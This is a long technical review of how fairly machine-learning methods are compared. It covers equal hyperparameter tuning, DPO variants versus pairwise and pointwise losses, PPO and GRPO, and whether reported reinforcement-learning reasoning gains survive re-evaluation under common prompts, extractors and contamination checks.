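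A biased estimate can be better than an unbiased one for choosing between methods. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. A bias that lowers both models' estimates partly cancels when they are compared, but extra variance does not. The choice of estimator matters much less if the team has tried many more settings than the largest budget it plots.

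These formulas all assume that the settings are a random sample from the search range, so they don't apply when a researcher adjusts settings by hand after seeing each result. If the scores are noisy, the curve also includes selection bias and can rise even when tuning achieves nothing. A team can avoid this bias by ranking the settings on a selection set and then applying the same weights to their test scores. The result is the expected test score of the setting that a search of size n would choose.

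### Fair searches in classic reinforcement learning

Patterson and colleagues distinguish three reasons for trying many hyperparameter settings: to learn how sensitive an algorithm is to them, to find its best possible performance, or to predict how it will perform in deployment. The best-tuned score measures only the second, which they call *idealised performance*. In most deployments, such as cooling a data centre, nobody can try dozens of settings on the real system first. Patterson and colleagues generally advise against reporting the best setting for each environment, because researchers can so easily fool themselves with it.

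They recommend that researchers who do report it at least test the same number of settings for every algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and another has two, six values for the first correspond to a three-by-two grid for the second. This gives each algorithm the same number of chances to get lucky, but the quality of the search can still differ, since six points cover a line more densely than a plane, and a badly placed range can miss the good values entirely. They advise extending the range if the best value lies at its edge.

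They also propose a way to express uncertainty about the tuned score. The researcher resamples the runs of every setting, records the highest resampled average, and repeats this many times. The spread of those maxima shows how much the tuned score depends on the particular runs. But the procedure can't remove the selection bias, because the average of the resampled maxima is never lower than the best average in the original data.

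Equal tuning budgets still leave a subtler advantage, which Patterson and colleagues call the *designer's curse*. The inventors of an algorithm know it better than anyone, and have already discarded versions and environments that didn't suit it. To illustrate this, Patterson and colleagues pretended that a plain Q-learning agent with a neural network was a new algorithm, and compared it with DQN on a lunar landing task. DQN with default settings, which had been tuned for a different environment, looked much worse than the "new" algorithm. After they retuned DQN for the landing task, it improved so much that the flattering comparison no longer held.

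Showing that a baseline fails is harder than showing that a new method works. One good setting is enough to show that the new method can solve a problem, but showing that the baseline can't solve it requires a wide search for a setting that works. The safest shortcut is to test on environments where the baseline's inventors reported good results, since they presumably tuned it thoroughly there.

### Details in the code

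Some tuning never appears in a table of hyperparameters. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO usually beats the older TRPO. The official explanation is clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one update. But the standard PPO code also rescaled rewards, normalised observations, lowered the learning rate over time and made several other small changes. Engstrom and colleagues removed these details from PPO and added them to TRPO, and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage.

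Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied such choices on a much larger scale in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They implemented more than 50 design choices in a single code base and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. Papers rarely mention how the last layer of the policy network is initialised, but this was one of the more important choices. Making that layer's initial weights about 100 times smaller noticeably improved performance.

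Two programs can therefore perform very differently even when their papers list the same algorithm name and hyperparameters. A baseline score copied from another paper reflects these hidden differences, so a fair comparison requires running both methods in the same code.

### Tuning a method that isn't allowed to experiment

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as factory or hospital logs, because experimenting would be expensive or dangerous. Many researchers nevertheless tune offline methods by running each candidate policy in a simulator and keeping the best, even though the method is supposed to work without that information.

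In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) argue that papers should state how many policies they tested live, which they call the *online evaluation budget*. They plotted expected-best-score curves against this budget for tasks in robotics, finance and energy management, and found that the preferred algorithm changed with the budget. When only a few live tests were available, *behavioural cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions, was often a better choice than more sophisticated offline algorithms, which can need many more trials to find a good setting.

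### Eight preference methods on equal terms

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO and claimed that many of them beat it. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with seven of these variants under a common procedure, using about 651 GPU-days.

Gorbatovski and colleagues first had to make the methods comparable. Most variants start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning, but ORPO and ASFT normally start from the raw pretrained model and combine fine-tuning with preference training. These two also lack β, the hyperparameter that DPO uses to control how strongly the model responds to each preference. The researchers therefore moved supervised fine-tuning into a separate first stage for every method and added a β to ORPO and ASFT.

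Adding the separate stage and tuning β both improved ORPO and ASFT. In a preliminary experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent, slightly above DPO's 23.4, and raised ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4. In the main experiment, tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Someone comparing the original ORPO with DPO would have attributed the gap to DPO's loss function, though it came largely from the training pipeline.

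In the main experiments, they fine-tuned each model on about 208,000 conversations and then trained it on about 61,000 preference pairs. They planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, which both use a language model to judge the answers, and repeated the comparison on maths problems with checkable answers. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates for two Llama models and the average maths accuracy for a Qwen model, all in per cent. "Pairwise" and "pointwise" describe the form of the loss function.

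| Method | Loss | Llama 3B, best setting | Llama 8B, best setting | Llama 8B, mean of top three settings | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
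| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 30.8 |

Most of the claimed advantages over DPO disappear with equal tuning. On the small Llama model, DPO scores highest, and all eight methods are within about a point of each other. On the larger model, three methods beat DPO by 0.8 to 1.4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so these leads could easily be noise. In maths, DPO and ORPO tie for first. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods beat the reference summaries in over 90 per cent of comparisons, and ASFT beats them in 87 per cent.

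Whether ORPO wins depends on the statistic. It has the highest single score on the 8-billion-parameter model, but the lowest average over its three best settings of any pairwise method.

### The difference that remains

A clear gap separates the two kinds of loss function. Let r_w be the score that the model in training gives to the preferred answer and r_l its score for the rejected one. In DPO, the score is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since the start of preference training. A *pairwise* loss depends only on the difference between the scores. DPO's loss is

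−log σ(β(r_w − r_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A *pointwise* loss instead pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately, as ASFT does:

−log σ(β r_w) − log σ(−β r_l).

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise methods beat the pointwise ones by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on ArenaHard. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B, a model from a different family. In a permutation test on the 8-billion-parameter results, grouping the methods into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest gap of all 70 possible groupings on each of four measures (p = 0.014). On the 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed.

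The sweeps were less equal than planned, but the pointwise methods, which lost, got the most tuning. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the listed ranges give them between 24 and 36 combinations each, compared with 18 each for DPO and IPO and 7 for SimPO, which got only one learning rate. The team also appears to have chosen the settings using the same AlpacaEval scores it reports. With a standard error of 0.8, that could inflate a score by about 1.1 points for a search over 7 equally good settings and 1.7 points for a search over 36. This difference of about 0.6 points is far too small to explain a gap of 5 points.

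Gorbatovski and colleagues ran an even cleaner test by keeping the score r fixed and changing only the loss. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen with the scoring rule of a recent method, AlphaPO, once with a pairwise loss and once with a pointwise loss. The pairwise version solved 31.6 per cent of the maths problems and the pointwise version 29.2 per cent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 0.2 points.

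They suggest an explanation for the dependence on model size. Adding 5 to both answers' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses part of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which doesn't help rank the answers. The model has capacity to spare on very easy tasks, and both kinds of training do poorly on very hard ones, so the difference should appear on tasks in between.

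That account could explain away almost any null result, since a task without a gap can always be called too easy or too hard. But a toy experiment supports it. The team trained tiny networks of one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers, with 1,000 seeds per configuration. When some prompts had higher scores overall, pointwise losses did worse than the others, most clearly at around three units, and matched them above four. Without that difference between prompts, all the losses did equally well.

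### The same settings are not the same tuning

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, instead sought a fair comparison by giving every method identical settings. Li implemented 51 algorithms in one code base and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. None of the variants scored significantly higher than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after correcting for the 19 comparisons. SimPO scored significantly lower, by 11.5 points.

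The first result agrees with the tuned comparison, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, more than many papers claim for a new method, but given the variation between runs, it needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test. The experiment shows that most variants make little difference on this task, but it doesn't rule out useful gains from some of them.

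SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 for every method, which is within the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for DPO. Their best values for SimPO were between 0.5 and 20. β multiplies quantities of very different size in the two loss functions, so a value that suits one method can work badly for the other. SimPO also has a target margin, γ, by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other answer's. Li's ratio of γ to β was 5, while Gorbatovski and colleagues never selected a ratio above 0.8.

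The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion, under the same β, it came first with 85.8 per cent, ahead of DPO with 83.9. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but the best settings may change with scale too, and only a sweep at each size could separate the two explanations.

A seed count can also overstate the number of independent runs. In Li's study, a fault in the data-loading code made supposedly different seeds produce identical training runs. Li found this only afterwards, and then reran five algorithms at 1.5 billion parameters, with three working seeds each.

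### PPO, GRPO and simpler methods

Reinforcement learning on language models has its own competing algorithms. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and reinforces answers that do better than predicted. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest of the three, raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, without the clipping that PPO and GRPO use to limit each update.

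In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed parts of GRPO one at a time and trained three small models with each version. Their preferred version, RGRA, keeps GRPO's within-group comparison but drops the clipping. The table gives average scores on five English maths benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
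|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA (no clipping) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO without negative feedback | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

RGRA leads by 1 point or less, and each combination has only one score, with no estimate of run-to-run variation. More than half of its lead on the smallest model comes from one small benchmark, where it scored 10.0 against 7.5. On two Chinese benchmarks it led by over 3 points on both Qwen models but trailed by a similar margin on Llama. These results are much stronger evidence that clipping is unnecessary here than that removing it helps. The scores may be close because the two algorithms compute the same gradient. This happens if the software makes only one update per batch of answers, since the policy hasn't yet moved when the update begins and clipping has no effect.

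Removing the group comparison had a larger effect, at least on the Qwen models. REINFORCE on raw rewards scored 6.4 points below GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and lower than that model had scored before training.

Other comparisons disagree about the order:

- *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle for 250 steps. PPO reached a reward of 0.567 and GRPO 0.575, which the paper reasonably calls comparable.
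- *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. REINFORCE was the most accurate overall, and GRPO often collapsed during training.
- Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, got the best results from DAPO, a modified GRPO, after switching off one of its advertised improvements. This component, called dynamic sampling, replaces groups of answers that are all right or all wrong.
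- Li found that GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but two other versions of GRPO's loss did far worse under the same settings, one of them scoring only 5 per cent.

The collapses are the hardest results to interpret because they have two possible explanations. GRPO may be less stable than REINFORCE on search tasks, or its learning rate may have been too high for that setup, which the web-agent experiment shows can happen. Distinguishing between the two would require a learning-rate sweep for each algorithm.

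*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) ran extensive sweeps for both PPO and GRPO. Its main figure shows the runs with the highest reward gains among those with smooth learning curves. Requiring a smooth curve is a second selection step, which can hide how often each algorithm becomes unstable. An appendix shows the other runs, so readers can check how typical those in the main figure are.

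### When robustness is the real advantage

Defenders of a new method can reply that equal tuning hides how well the method works with little tuning. Few users can do 24 training runs, and a method that works at the first attempt may serve them better than one with slightly higher peak performance. On this view, a poorly tuned baseline fairly represents the results people get in practice.

Ahrabian and colleagues tested this idea in 2024, when SimPO was new. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length. They ran a grid search for each method and used a separate reward model to judge the answers. The three methods were nearly equal at their best settings. SimPO's answer beat DPO's in 51.1 per cent of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5 per cent. Even that small lead is doubtful, because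 the grid had 24 combinations of SimPO's own hyperparameters and only 5 values of DPO's.

At more ordinary settings, the methods differed more. When the team compared each method at the 75th percentile of its results, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3 per cent. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the starting model. SimPO and LN-DPO both scored higher than DPO when averaged over the whole grid. A user with time for one or two runs would have had a good reason to prefer SimPO or LN-DPO, but a table of best scores would barely have shown their advantage.

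The left end of the expected-best-score curve, where few settings have been tried, measures this kind of robustness. The value at one setting is the average score over the search range, and the values at two or three settings show how much a small search adds. A low percentile of the scores, such as the 10th, shows how bad an unlucky choice can be. Comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline shows none of this, because it uses the method's best score after a large search and the baseline's score at a single setting.

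But these statistics depend on the search range. If a team has already narrowed its own method's range to good values but gives the baseline a wide range, its method will look robust. Ahrabian and colleagues widened their ranges until the scores levelled off or became extremely variable, which is a reasonable safeguard.

Robustness on one task also doesn't guarantee that a setting will work well on another. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO on six combinations of model and task, the best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.5 to 20 for SimPO. A team can test a default setting by choosing it on some tasks and reporting its score on others. Patterson and colleagues note that Atari researchers have done this by tuning on five games and keeping the settings fixed for the rest of the 57.

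## Do reported reasoning gains survive re-evaluation?

For many RLVR papers, the most important baseline is the model before training. If a team scores that model with an unsuitable prompt or misreads its answers, training will seem to help more than it did. If the team has released its trained checkpoint, outsiders can check for this without repeating the training by scoring both models under the same evaluation protocol.

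### How much the protocol can change a score

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested nine models on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Five were versions of that model that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The other three had 7 billion parameters and were trained only by imitation.

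| What they changed | Largest change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, which excludes the least likely next words | 8 |
| Computing cluster, five compared | 8 |
| Evaluation software, two packages compared | 4.5 |

Instruction-tuned models did best with a maths-specific prompt in their own chat format, and worse with the bare question. A low limit on answer length also lowered scores, because it cut off the reasoning before the model reached a result.

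The table shows the largest effects among several models and tests, so its figures overstate the typical effect. Some of them also include evaluation noise. If each cluster's AIME score averages ten evaluations, noise alone would put the best of five clusters about 4.5 points above the worst. The paper also reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluation seeds, but a score based on thirty independent answers can have a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst evaluation.

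### The re-scored models

Hochlehnert and colleagues then scored more than 30 models on six maths benchmarks, using the same software and hardware. They used ten evaluation seeds for the AIME and AMC tests and three for the rest, and tuned the sampling settings for each model, including the baselines. The table shows some of the scores as per cent correct, with the standard deviation across evaluations. Each group lists the starting model first.

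| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
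| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |

Open-RS's reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks disappeared on re-evaluation. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero still clearly outperformed their starting models. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from a model with no instruction training, gained 19 points on MATH-500.

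LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 10 and 7 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025, which came out after their starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Choosing checkpoints or settings by AIME 2024 score would produce the same pattern, and so would a starting model that had been trained on the older problems.

Two of the paper's broader conclusions are less well supported than the results in its table. It concludes that instruction tuning usually beats reinforcement learning, because Qwen's official instruction-tuned models mostly score higher than other teams' RLVR models. But Qwen's developers had also used reinforcement learning on those models. The paper also concludes that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. However, several of the fine-tuned models were trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which got much of its ability from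 reinforcement learning, so that method contributed to their success too.

Open Reasoner Zero scored 31.6 on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, and the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 34.9. But the paper describes Open Reasoner Zero as ahead of the Qwen model on every benchmark.

### Do the gains fall within the noise?

The paper's opening figure shows that the improvements of recent methods on AIME 2024 fall within the chance variation in the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline's scores. According to the caption, the methods do not significantly outperform the baseline, but the paper's text makes an exception for DeepScaleR. The statistics support this exception better than they support the caption's claim.

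The ± figures describe how much single evaluations vary. The published scores are averages of ten evaluations, whose standard error is smaller by a factor of √10, so about a third as large. For DeepScaleR, the difference from the baseline is 37.0 − 28.7 = 8.3 points, with a standard error of

√(6.6²/10 + 4.8²/10) = 2.6 points.

The lead is more than three standard errors (p ≈ 0.005). For STILL-3, the difference is 6.0 points with a standard error of 2.3 (p ≈ 0.02). Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement for STILL-3, but the difference in their own numbers is significant on this test.

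*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same models with 32 sampled answers per problem, which helps in judging how seriously to take these leads.

| Lead over R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 95% interval | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | −3.4 to 5.4 | −0.2 |
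| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.1 to 10.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 2.8 to 13.8 | 7.4 |

DeepScaleR kept its lead, but STILL-3 lost almost all of its own. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared nine trained models with this baseline on six benchmarks, which makes 54 comparisons. If none of the models were really better, almost three false positives would be expected at the 5 per cent level, and STILL-3's result may be one of them. The comparisons also share a baseline, which scored 28.7 in one study and 31.2 in the other, and a baseline score that was low by chance would make every model trained from it look better.

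Some of the reported gains fall within the noise, but at least one, DeepScaleR's, does not. Ten evaluations each are enough to tell DeepScaleR and its baseline apart, although a single evaluation of DeepScaleR could easily score below a single evaluation of the baseline.

These intervals cover evaluation noise but not the choice of problems. If DeepScaleR's true gain varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, using 30 problems would add a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points, and raise the total to 4.5. An 8.3-point lead on AIME 2024 alone would then no longer be significant. However, DeepScaleR also led by 8.0 points on the 30 new problems of AIME 2025. Averaged over both years, the lead is about 8 points with a standard error of about 3, so it probably isn't due to one year's choice of problems.

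The re-evaluation also doesn't capture variation between training runs, because DeepScaleR is a single released checkpoint. It therefore supports a claim about that model, but not yet about the method used to train it.

It also doesn't explain Open-RS3's published score of 46.7 per cent on AIME 2024, which is 17 points above the model's re-scored average. That gap is 2.7 times the typical standard deviation of the three Open-RS models, so one ordinary evaluation would rarely produce such a high score. Picking the highest of 50 equally noisy scores would add about 14 points on average, which would account for most of the gap. Different prompts or grading could also have contributed.

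### Seven papers with low baselines

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay about seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Some of these papers made surprising claims, for instance that a model improves after training on a single example, or with rewards unrelated to the right answer. Prabhu also co-authored the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the two criticisms aren't independent.

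The essay compares each paper's score for its starting model with the score in the model's official release or in the standardised re-evaluation. In most cases the paper's score was much lower. The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. It reported a starting accuracy of 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 per cent.

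| Reward used in training | Gain reported by Shao and colleagues | Final score | Difference from 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

These models are supposed to write their final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. Measured against the higher baseline, rewarding them only for using this command gives no improvement, and the other gains shrink by half or more. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced much of the reported improvement without any training.

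A reader of the essay pointed out a gap in this argument: the essay did not re-score the trained models. If the better protocol raised every score by 15 points, both before and after training, the original gains would not change, and the last column of the table would compare two protocols.

The essay's authors agreed that it would be ideal to score all the models the same way, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers had not released checkpoints. They noted that two other papers had also measured about 64 per cent for the same starting model. They restated their main point by asking whether reinforcement learning is improving reasoning if changing the sampling settings raises accuracy. The reader concluded more narrowly that the seven papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims. That conclusion seems right, because a low baseline makes a gain uncertain, but only re-scoring the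 trained model can show how much of the gain was false.

At least one such model was available soon afterwards. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues tested the released checkpoint of the one-example method for Qwen2.5-7B and got 71.2 per cent on MATH-500. That is about 30 points above the 41.6 they measured for the starting model, but only about 7 points above the starting model's standardised score of 64.6.

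### Nonsense prompts and random rewards

The authors of *Spurious Rewards* responded with more experiments. They scored the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The words "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| From the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another RLVR project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
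| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The low baseline was therefore a real measurement, made with the developer's own prompt. Adding meaningless placeholder text raised accuracy by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that this sensitivity makes absolute scores from different papers hard to compare. The placeholder was a lucky find, since other irrelevant prompts did not always help.

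Unreadable answers explain only part of the differences. "Math Problem:" gave the fewest readable answers but still beat the default prompt.

Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt, which partly answers the reader's objection. Runs with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores despite starting up to 14 points apart, so a better prompt raised the score before training much more than the score after it. If all three runs ended near 78.5, training on correct answers gained about 15 points from the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, compared with 29 from the default. On this evidence, the choice of prompt roughly doubled the apparent gain, as the critics argued, but a substantial gain remained, as Shao and colleagues maintained. The abstract of the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still gives the gains as 21.4 and 29.1 points.

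The paper's main warning holds whatever the exact baseline is. Any gain from random rewards must come from something the model could already do. Llama and OLMo models hardly improved with such rewards, or got worse. A team that tests a new reward only on Qwen models may therefore credit it with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations for the gains from random ones.

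- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues blame the rule in GRPO that limits each update. With their settings, a word's probability earns no further credit once it has grown by 20 per cent. A word with probability 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024. A word with probability 0.85 never reaches it, since the limit would be 1.02. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes its reasoning as Python code in 65 per cent of answers, and it is right in 61 per cent of those, compared with 28 per cent of the others. More code therefore means a higher score.
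- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that if Qwen's gains came from strong maths skills, random rewards should also work on a clean test. On such a test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
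- **Model strength.** Other researchers find the clipping effect too small to matter and report gains from random rewards on some models outside the Qwen family.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues support part of the clipping account with a toy problem in which two actions are equally good. Plain REINFORCE favoured neither action, while GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. This shows that GRPO can have such a bias, but not that the bias accounts for 21 points on MATH-500.

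When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards gave no improvement on average across several training seeds, but some individual runs still reached high scores.

### Matching attempts and checking for memorised tests

Tu and colleagues examined better-known models as well as small ones. They collected 14 published scores for seven models and measured each again with the same grader, number of attempts and family of prompts. Some of the published scores were averages over 64 answers per problem and others over five, so a difference between the original and new scores doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake.

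Eight of the 14 published scores were higher than the new ones and six were lower, which doesn't look like general inflation. On AIME 2024, however, six of the seven published scores were higher, and the seven averaged 5.2 points above the new ones. On the other benchmarks, published scores averaged 0.8 points below the new ones. Open-RS3 accounts for much of the AIME gap, but the average gap without it is still 3.5 points. Selecting for high scores should inflate results most on AIME 2024, because teams compete hardest on it and it has only 30 problems.

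The paper also reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered in a set of factual questions, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was 17.4 per cent for the original model and 17.1 per cent for the trained one. The trained model can still get a higher total score because it guesses more, but it would also give users many more wrong answers. A version trained by imitation behaved almost the same way, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

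Tu and colleagues tested for contamination by showing models the first 80 per cent of each problem and checking whether they could complete the text and answer correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58 per cent of MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2025. The researchers take this contrast as a sign that the model had already seen MATH-500. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model solves only 6.6 per cent of AIME 2025 problems even when shown them in full.

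Comparing two years of AIME is fairer because the problems are about equally hard. Given just 40 per cent of each problem's text, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 5 of the 30 problems from 2024 correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would almost never achieve that. The model's training data very probably included some of those problems. This contamination raises the starting model's score too, but reinforcement learning can add to the benefit by making the model more likely to use what it has memorized.

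### The same answer in a different place

The most careful re-evaluation from 2026, *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), scores both the starting model and the trained one, which the essay on seven papers could not do. It studies *answer extractors*, the programs that find the final answer in a model's text. Many look first, or only, for a boxed answer, so a model that states the right answer in an ordinary sentence gets no credit.

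Lyu tested four 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL projects, trained mainly on maths, and their starting models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. With answer extractors copied from public code, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than their starting models. Lyu then rescored the same outputs with a single extractor that accepts an answer whether it is boxed or in the text, and the gain fell to 4.0 points. Pooling the comparisons, Lyu attributes 82 per cent of the original gain to answer format (interval 77 to 87 per cent). The estimate was 77 per cent when language models read the answers without knowing which model had written them.

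The cause is that models box their answers more often after training. Among answers that Lyu's extractor could read, 27 per cent contained a box before training and 58 per cent did afterwards. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only to 79 per cent. The choice of extractor could also reverse a result. On one set of science questions, two extractors that read only the box gave a gain of 30.6 points, one that also reads letters in the text gave a gain of 1.0, and one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8.

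This doesn't mean that 82 per cent of published gains are false, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests for which their authors hadn't used them. The result also doesn't carry over to ordinary maths tests, where nearly all the readable answers were in a box both before and after training. Only one larger pair had a gain to divide, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training with DAPO. Format accounted for 2 per cent of that gain, with an interval from −19 to 20 per cent, and the starting model already used the box when asked.

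### Large gains that hold up

Reinforcement learning now produces large gains in leading models, and none of these re-evaluations suggests otherwise. The failures concern mainly papers on small models and comparisons in which methods differ by a few points. Under the common protocol of Tu and colleagues, several models improved by far more than a change of prompt or sampling settings would plausibly explain:

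| Starting model and trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v2 | 31.2 → 51.8 | 24.1 → 32.9 | 49.5 → 61.7 |
| R1-Distill-14B, AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 67.8 → 77.3 | 48.3 → 66.0 | 70.9 → 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 15.6 → 51.6 | 9.2 → 37.0 | 38.1 → 57.3 |

The gains on AIME 2025 are especially good evidence because the test was too new for the starting models to have memorised. The 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.3 per cent on it, compared with 43.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the long reasoning training.

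Small models can gain a lot too. Nemotron and Open-RS3 both have 1.5 billion parameters and the same starting point, but Nemotron's developers trained it for much longer. Nemotron gained 20.6 points on AIME 2024, while Open-RS3 lost 0.2.

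## Can picking the best checkpoint hide reward over-optimisation?

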